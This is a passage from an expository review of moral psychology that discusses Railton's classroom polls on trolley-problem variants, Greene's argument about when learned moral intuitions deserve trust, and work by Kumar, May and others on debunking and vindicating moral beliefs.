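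Railton finds this promising but thinks it makes the persistence of the intuition puzzling. Stored values eventually fade, as his habit of flipping the cellar switch would if the light stayed broken. Yet philosophers who have thought about Footbridge for years still feel that pushing the man is much worse than pulling the lever.

Cushman can fairly reply that the cellar habit fades because each flip of the switch leaves Railton in the dark, whereas nobody who thinks about Footbridge ever pushes the man and sees five people survive. Every ordinary shove they see also confirms the value they have already learned for shoving. Experiments from Falk Lieder's group, in which people turned away from moral strategies that had led to bad outcomes, also suggest that moral habits seem to respond to outcomes when there are any. But Cushman also cites evidence that imagined rewards can train stored values,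 and philosophers have imagined those five survivors many times.

### The class polls

Railton looked for cases that would separate the use of force from the judgment that an act is wrong. He put them to students in his introductory ethics classes, who answered anonymously on handheld devices, usually within half a minute.

In Bus, you and a large man are getting off a crowded bus when a suicide bomber runs at the closing doors. If you shove the man into the bomber, he and the bomber will die on the pavement. If you don't, you and the man will be safe, but the bomb will kill five passengers. In Beckon, a large man stands across the track and can't see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five workers. In Wave, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth person will see you too, step onto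 the track and die.

The table also includes Loop, an older case in which the sidetrack rejoins the main line. The trolley stops only because it hits a large worker standing on the loop. The figures are the most recent ones in Railton's 2017 paper.

| Case | Should act | Should not | Students | Would trust a friend who did it more | The same | Less | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 13% | 45 | 26% | 56% | 18% | 39 |
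| Loop | 90% | 7% | 41 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 38 | 20% | 68% | 13% | 40 |
| Footbridge | 41% | 59% | 44 | 0% | 21% | 78% | 33 |
| Beckon | 42% | 58% | 38 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 42 |
| Bus | 70% | 28% | 42 | 41% | 39% | 20% | 44 |

An aversion to shoving can't by itself explain the students' answers. Most approved of the violent shove in Bus, and most disapproved of beckoning in Beckon, which involves no force and nearly the same gesture as Wave. The majority against beckoning was only 22 of 38 students, which could easily be chance. The contrast with Wave is much firmer, since 33 of 38 would wave and only 16 of 38 would beckon.

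These cases don't test all of Cushman's theory. He suggests that people also attach a stored value to adopting harm as a *goal*. The theory can therefore distinguish Beckon, where the man's death is part of the plan, from Wave, where it is a side effect. Bus may resemble self-defence, where shoving has a different history. Loop is the hardest case for him to explain, because the plan there also depends on the trolley hitting the man, yet 90% of the students approved.

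### From the act to the person

Railton suggests that people judge the act partly by asking what kind of person would do it. Most people could pull a lever in an emergency. Someone who can throw a man off a bridge, or lure him to his death with a friendly gesture, probably lacks a resistance that most people have. The students have a model of how character leads to conduct, and they use it in reverse to infer character from the act. This would explain why hardly anyone distrusted the person who waved, while nearly four in five distrusted the person who beckoned.

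He also asked which potential victims had seemed closest when the students pictured the scene. In Footbridge, 58% named the single man, as did 65% in Beckon, where he stands across the track, and 16% in Wave. In Bus, 53% named the five passengers. Railton thinks that the man in Beckon seems close because the plan depends on his trusting you, and that Bus feels like a group defending itself.

Students might distrust someone simply because they disapprove of the action. Railton replies that 41% of the class had said they should push the man, yet nobody trusted a pusher more and 78% trusted one less. The Footbridge numbers don't quite rule this explanation out, because about 26 students voted against pushing and about 26 distrusted the pusher, so they could be the same people. The Beckon results support him better, because 33 students distrusted the beckoner and only 22 had voted against beckoning.

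The distrust may also be accurate. Railton cites Bartels and Pizarro, among others, who found that people willing to push score higher on measures of psychopathy, and Duke and Bègue, who found that willingness to push rises with blood alcohol. These are correlations, and many kind people could still be willing to push because they are thinking of the five.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) reports that students were also asked how they would feel if they had intervened and then visited the victim's family. For Switch, Loop and Wave, most expected to feel regret and guilt, and some thought the family might understand. For Footbridge and Beckon, they expected to feel regret and shame, with little hope that the family would understand. Railton takes the shame to mean that they expected others to see a flaw in their character.

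Railton calls the polls informal and no substitute for experiments. Students saw the results of each poll before answering later ones, and answering several cases in one session may have encouraged them to be consistent. The pattern has recurred year after year, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the method was much the same each time, so the recurrence does not rule out these influences.

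The polls also complicate Railton's claim that the intuition persists. By the end of one term, 56% of 54 students said they should push the man. In the 2020 chapter, he says that about 75% typically oppose pushing and that the gap between Switch and Footbridge tends to last all term. The gap may still have lasted in that class, because 56% is well below the usual support for pulling the lever. But discussion does seem to change some people's verdicts, and the feeling of unease may be more stable than the verdict.

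### Self-driving cars

If the intuition depends on judging a person, it should weaken when there is no person to judge. Railton therefore asked how society should program self-driving cars. Of 33 students, 82% wanted a car to swerve away from five pedestrians even if it killed one pedestrian on a side walkway. When swerving would instead kill the car's passenger, only 38% of 37 students approved. At the next class he asked the students whose point of view they had taken, and 66% said they had imagined themselves inside the car. After seeing this result, 57% approved of sacrificing the passenger, and a week later 63% did.

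Railton concludes that the gap closed because there was no driver whose psychology the students had to worry about. A simpler explanation is that the students had pictured themselves as the passenger, and the poll drew their attention to this. That would show that a bias towards oneself can fade quickly, but it wouldn't explain why the reluctance to push the man lasts. A better test would keep the trolley and the bridge but replace the person who pushes with a machine.

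### Artificial agents

In the 2020 chapter Railton asks how artificial agents could become sensitive to ethical concerns. He doubts that programmers can write in the right principles, because philosophers disagree about them and even an agreed principle doesn't settle what counts as harm in a given case or when a promise stops binding. He is equally doubtful about designing machines to align themselves with the preferences of the people around them, because children don't learn ethics that way. Three- and four-year-olds question adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair, and Railton wants machines to be able to refuse some commands too.

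Railton suggests starting machines off with curiosity and a default trust that experience can revise. An infant has to trust her eyes before she can gather any evidence that they are reliable, and she has to rely on adults before she can find out which of them to trust. Machines could likewise learn by watching and working with people. A self-driving car in a crowded holiday car park, for example, would have to learn when to push forward and when to give way.

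Railton hopes that ethical sensitivity acquired this way would be hard to remove without damaging a machine's general intelligence. His evidence is that psychopathic people also tend to have poor attention, impulse control and foresight. He concedes that "Machiavellian" people can be clever and successful, but replies that exploiting a community is easier than building one. But a machine that joins an existing human community wouldn't have to build one.

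Railton does not think a machine needs feelings either. It could simulate other people's states without sharing them, provided that it gave their goals weight for their own sake. In his account, infants do this through empathy. He says much less about what would lead a machine to do it, and says he has no expertise in how artificial ethical learning might proceed.

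## Whether learned moral intuitions deserve trust

Greene's paper in the special issue is about how often moral intuitions fail in the way a learned habit can when circumstances change. Railton, for example, learned from long experience to flip the cellar switch, and the habit became useless once the bulb had died. The paper replies to a 2014 article in which Railton argued that Greene, Haidt and others were too hard on intuition.

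### The lawyer and the jury

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, rejects the view that moral intuitions are "button-pushing" responses of the emotions. He cites neuroscience research that describes the emotional system as a flexible learning system. His main example is an invented defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented overwhelming evidence, but she has a growing feeling, which she can't explain, that she isn't reaching the jury. She drops her usual detached and meticulous style, speaks from the heart and wins the case.

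The jurors had found her usual style cold and condescending. Years in court and a lifetime of dealing with people had made her sensitive to signs of this that she couldn't have listed. Her feeling went against her habits, and she thought about it before acting on it, so it wasn't a reflex.

Railton invented the character in his jury example, so he could decide that the character was right about the jury. Studies of chess provide evidence that experience can produce good intuitions, because experts see strong moves at once and don't consider the bad moves that weaker players favour. But chess players find out who won, and people rarely get such a clear result after a moral decision.

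Railton also defends a reaction that Haidt had used to argue that reasons matter little in moral judgment. In Haidt's story, Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister, have sex once, using two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them but struggle to give a reason that fits the story, which Haidt calls "moral dumbfounding". Railton replies that the pair were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, which was reckless even though it turned out well. People may sense the danger without being able to explain it.

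In 2017 Railton defended the reluctance to push in Footbridge in a similar way. If people who would readily push tend to be callous, the reluctance reflects something real about character. Many philosophers judge acts by asking what a virtuous person would do, and even utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill cared more about cultivating good feelings than about calculating which single act was best. A society may be better off if its members find it very hard to throw someone off a bridge. But Railton accepts that a student can share the unease without considering it a decisive reason to let five people die.

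### What a good intuition requires

Greene agrees that learned intuitions can be smart, but he thinks they also need representative data and a good trainer, which sophisticated learning can't supply by itself. Experience fishing in the Caribbean would probably prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not on the ice in Manitoba. A good trainer is any source of feedback that matches the learner's values. A fishing instructor has to know which fish are worth catching, and that depends on whether the trainees want fish that are tasty, easy to sell or hard to reel in.

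A rat whose favourite food contains a slow, tasteless poison has plenty of experience to learn from, but the feedback is misleading because every meal is rewarding until the rat dies. A mental map of the maze won't save the rat unless the map shows that the food is poisoned.

Greene also distinguishes the flexibility of learning from the flexibility of what is learned. Suppose that 99 of every 100 shoves a woman has known about turned out badly, scored as −1, and one turned out well, scored as +1. Her stored value for shoving will settle at about −0.98. That is a very good estimate for a shove she knows nothing else about, but it doesn't change when she learns that a particular shove will save five lives. She can override her horror at pushing the man but can't make it go away. Thinking longer may not help, because a strong but mistaken feeling can dominate a careful judgment as easily as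 a quick one.

Railton could answer that moral intuitions come from a model of the whole situation rather than from stored values. In a footnote, Greene grants that some intuitions may come from such a model, but he argues that people can't inspect or adjust an unconscious model at will. If the grammar of English changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong, whereas a driver who hears that a party has moved can change her route at once. This is a good reply to the claim that models make intuition flexible, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong to begin with.

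Greene now regards the alarm as mostly learned rather than innate, but he thinks this does little to vindicate intuition. He sees evolution, culture and individual learning as forms of trial and error that work over different periods. An animal's inborn fear of predators may even be a better guide than anything it could learn in its own lifetime. His objection to the alarm in Footbridge is that it doesn't respond to the five workers, whether people inherited it or learned it.

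### Disputes between groups

Greene expects intuitions to do fairly well with problems he calls "Me vs. Us", in which one person's interests conflict with those of the group. Children get plenty of experience of hitting, stealing, lying and broken promises, and the people around them mostly give sensible feedback. He puts the lawyer's success in this category, along with the reaction to Mark and Julie, though he thinks evolution and culture did much of the learning behind that reaction.

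He expects bad training in "Us vs. Them" problems, where groups with different values or interests disagree, as they do over abortion, capital punishment and health insurance. A person's friends and neighbours tend to reward her for sharing their views, so her feelings come to match those views whether or not they are right. This can happen even with factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing.

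Greene illustrates this by changing the ending of Railton's story about the lawyer. In Railton's version, the defendant belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and the lawyer urges the jurors not to let race cloud their judgment. In Greene's version, the prosecutor reads the jury even better than she does and quietly plays on its prejudices, and the jury convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers were persuasive because they were in tune with other people, but that didn't make either of them morally right.

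People can also overcome such biases through learning, and Railton, like May, cites the shift in American attitudes to gay people as an example. Greene suspects that this case is unusual, because people seldom discover that a close relative belongs to a group they dislike. A White couple with strong racial prejudices, for example, won't suddenly discover that their child is Black.

Greene adds that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. That is true of the opposing positions, but not necessarily of the people who hold them. If 90% of people have the correct intuition about some question, only 10% are mistaken. So disagreement alone doesn't show that most people's intuitions are unreliable. The evidence that group loyalty shapes opinion on both sides is a stronger reason to doubt them.

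### The rats and the footbridge

The title of Greene's paper is a pun on Immanuel Kant's "categorical imperative", a moral command that applies regardless of what a person wants. Greene imagines three talking rats in a devaluation experiment, each with an urge to keep pressing a lever for food after it is full.

The three rats stand for Kant, Aristotle and Mill. Kant's rat says that it presses the lever out of duty and tries to derive the duty from pure reason. Aristotle's thinks that only a rat of poor character could leave such a lever alone. Mill's rat is a consequentialist, which means it holds that whether an act is right ultimately depends on its consequences alone. It feels the same urge to press but stops, a little uneasily, when it notices that pressing does no good.

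Greene thinks Footbridge puts people in the same position as the rats. Violence against an innocent person nearly always has bad results, but the philosopher posing the dilemma stipulates that this time it will have the best possible result. An intuition learned from ordinary violence is based on data that don't fit such a case.

Greene says the same about John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the most happiness overall. Rawls objected that utilitarianism could approve of slavery if slavery made people happier on the whole. Greene asks whether anyone would spend half their life as a slave to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a world in which slavery maximises happiness is very unlike ours, and our horror at real slavery is a poor guide to judging it.

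Critics often say that the utilitarian also relies on an intuition, that saving more lives is better. Greene accepts that every moral view rests on some basic claim about value, but he argues that the utilitarian's claim is about a goal, while the feeling against pushing is about a type of action. He concludes that people arrive at consequentialism when they apply model-based thinking to the first principles of morality.

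The argument is weaker for morality than for the lever. The third rat is right to stop pressing because the only point of pressing was to get food. Kant's followers deny that the only point of not killing people is to keep the number of deaths down, so the comparison with the rat depends on the consequentialist view they dispute. Valuing a goal also doesn't protect people from bad training, since they may also learn from their group which outcomes to count as good, and for whom.

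### Where Greene and Railton disagree

Greene says that he and Railton have "no fundamental disagreement" about the general strengths and weaknesses of learned intuition. Railton's 2014 article had warned that biased or unrepresentative experience produces biased responses, and it mentioned racism. Greene compares their exchange to one between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled judgment. Kahneman and Klein ended up agreeing that an intuition is likely to be good if the environment is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

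Greene and Railton disagree partly about emphasis. Greene thinks Railton treats what should be the main point as a caveat, because Greene wants moral philosophy to settle disagreements and therefore concentrates on cases where intuitions conflict. He states this aim without defending it. Someone who mostly wants to know how to treat her friends could accept everything he says about learning and still trust her intuitions most days.

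In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman argues that research on the brain helps to vindicate intuition as a guide to personal conduct, even if utilitarian reasoning is the best way to find the correct moral standard. Greene would not object to much of this, since he also thinks consequentialists should rely on good habits most of the time.

Greene and Railton do disagree about the factual question of what produces the intuition in Footbridge. Greene, following Cushman, attributes it to a learned aversion to violence. Railton points out that cases like Footbridge also produce more activity in a brain network that people use to simulate situations and other minds, which suggests that people may be modelling these cases more, not less. This evidence is weak because the same network also serves memory and planning. Greene suggests that shoving the man in Bus may trigger the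 usual aversion, but that the context makes it easy to override. He would himself feel better about letting the man fall into the bomber than pushing him.

Answering this question would not settle whether to push. Most people who would push may be callous, as Railton claims, even if Greene is right that pushing would be the best thing to do.

### Debunking and vindication

Greene's argument is an example of debunking, which means using the origin of a moral belief to argue that it is unjustified. The belief may still be true. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give the general form of such arguments, where B is a set of beliefs and P is the process that produces them:

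1. B is mainly based on P.
2. P is defective.
3. So B is unjustified.

The first premise is a matter for psychology, but the second needs a moral assumption. If racial bias turned out to drive people's beliefs about who deserves blame, those beliefs would be unjustified because race is irrelevant to blame. Psychologists can find the bias, but they can't establish by experiment that race is irrelevant.

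Kumar and May argue that attempts to debunk very large sets of moral beliefs face a dilemma. Some processes that shape these beliefs are clearly defective but have too little influence. For example, the order in which people hear two moral dilemmas shouldn't affect their answers, but in most studies it shifts the average answer slightly or not at all. Other processes, such as emotion, may well underlie a great many moral beliefs, but it is much harder to show that they are defective in general. Greene himself thinks that emotional learning serves people well in everyday life.

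They target a version of the argument that Greene published in 2014. His paper in the special issue is less vulnerable to the dilemma, because he specifies when learning goes wrong. But its argument still covers nearly all public moral controversy. To debunk a particular belief about capital punishment, for example, he would need to show that group loyalty is its main basis, not just one influence among several.

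In *Moral vindications*, his own paper for the issue, Kumar considers the opposite possibility, that the origin of a moral belief could help to justify it. A vindication reverses the second premise of the debunking argument, so the premises become that B is mainly based on P and that P is reliable for beliefs of this kind. For example, a child might come to believe that hitting is wrong by noticing that it hurts. The way she learned it supports the belief, provided that other people's pain matters morally. Greene's two requirements, good data and good training, are what would make the process reliable.

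Kumar returned to the idea in *Empirical Vindication of Moral Luck* (2019). Moral luck is the tendency to judge people partly by results they couldn't control, as when we blame one careless driver more than another because a child happened to run into the road. It is a hard test for the idea because many people think, on reflection, that luck should be irrelevant to blame.

### Comparing like cases

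Kumar and May recommend debunking small sets of beliefs by checking whether people treat like cases alike. Kumar had worked on this approach with Campbell, whose paper in the special issue is about learning from moral inconsistency.

Suppose a teacher accepts one student's excuse for a late essay and rejects the same excuse from another. If she can find no relevant difference between the two, she has to change at least one of her judgments, and changing either would make them consistent. But if she realises that she was lenient only because the first student is a friend's son, she has a reason to give up the leniency. If she does, she has corrected a moral judgment without anyone rewarding or punishing her.

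People may need help noticing inconsistencies in their own moral judgments. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. Participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's moral judgments than in their own, and the same was true of non-moral judgments. This favours arguing with other people over reflecting alone. It also gives some hope for disputes between groups, since each side can point out the other's inconsistencies. But looking for inconsistencies won't expose a bad principle that a group applies consistently.

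### Intuitions as evidence in philosophy

Philosophers often reject a theory because it clashes with an intuition about a case. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, examines whether the new research on learning justifies this practice. It uses the term "rational learning strategy" for the argument that the research does justify it, and attributes versions of that argument to Railton and to James Woodward and John Allman. The paper accepts that the learning mechanisms are surprisingly sophisticated, but denies that this allows philosophers to appeal to their intuitions without giving reasons to trust them.

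A learner can handle evidence perfectly and still go wrong if the evidence is poor. A child who applied the size principle without error to a set of unfair scoldings would learn an unfair rule. Woodward and Allman suggest that people can sense, without experience of torture, that it is a bad way to get information, because they have seen people deliberately hurt each other in other ways. A philosopher who relied on that feeling would have to explain why experience of those other cases carries over to torture.

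Railton also thinks that intuitions can be mistaken. He and his critic disagree mainly about whether people need reasons to trust their intuitions before relying on them. Railton thinks they don't, and compares intuition to perception, which people are entitled to trust until they find a reason for doubt. The comparison only partly supports him, because someone who doubts her eyes can touch the object, but a moral intuition is much harder to check independently.

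Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that people with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs. In a moderately virtuous person, a misplaced emotion often comes with warning signs, such as a bad mood, unease about the emotion or other people's reactions. Someone who learns to notice these signs can stop many misplaced emotions from turning into false beliefs. Hutton's proposal suits everyday life better than it suits the disputes between groups that worry Greene, because if all of a person's friends share her mistaken feeling, their reactions won't warn her that it is mistaken.
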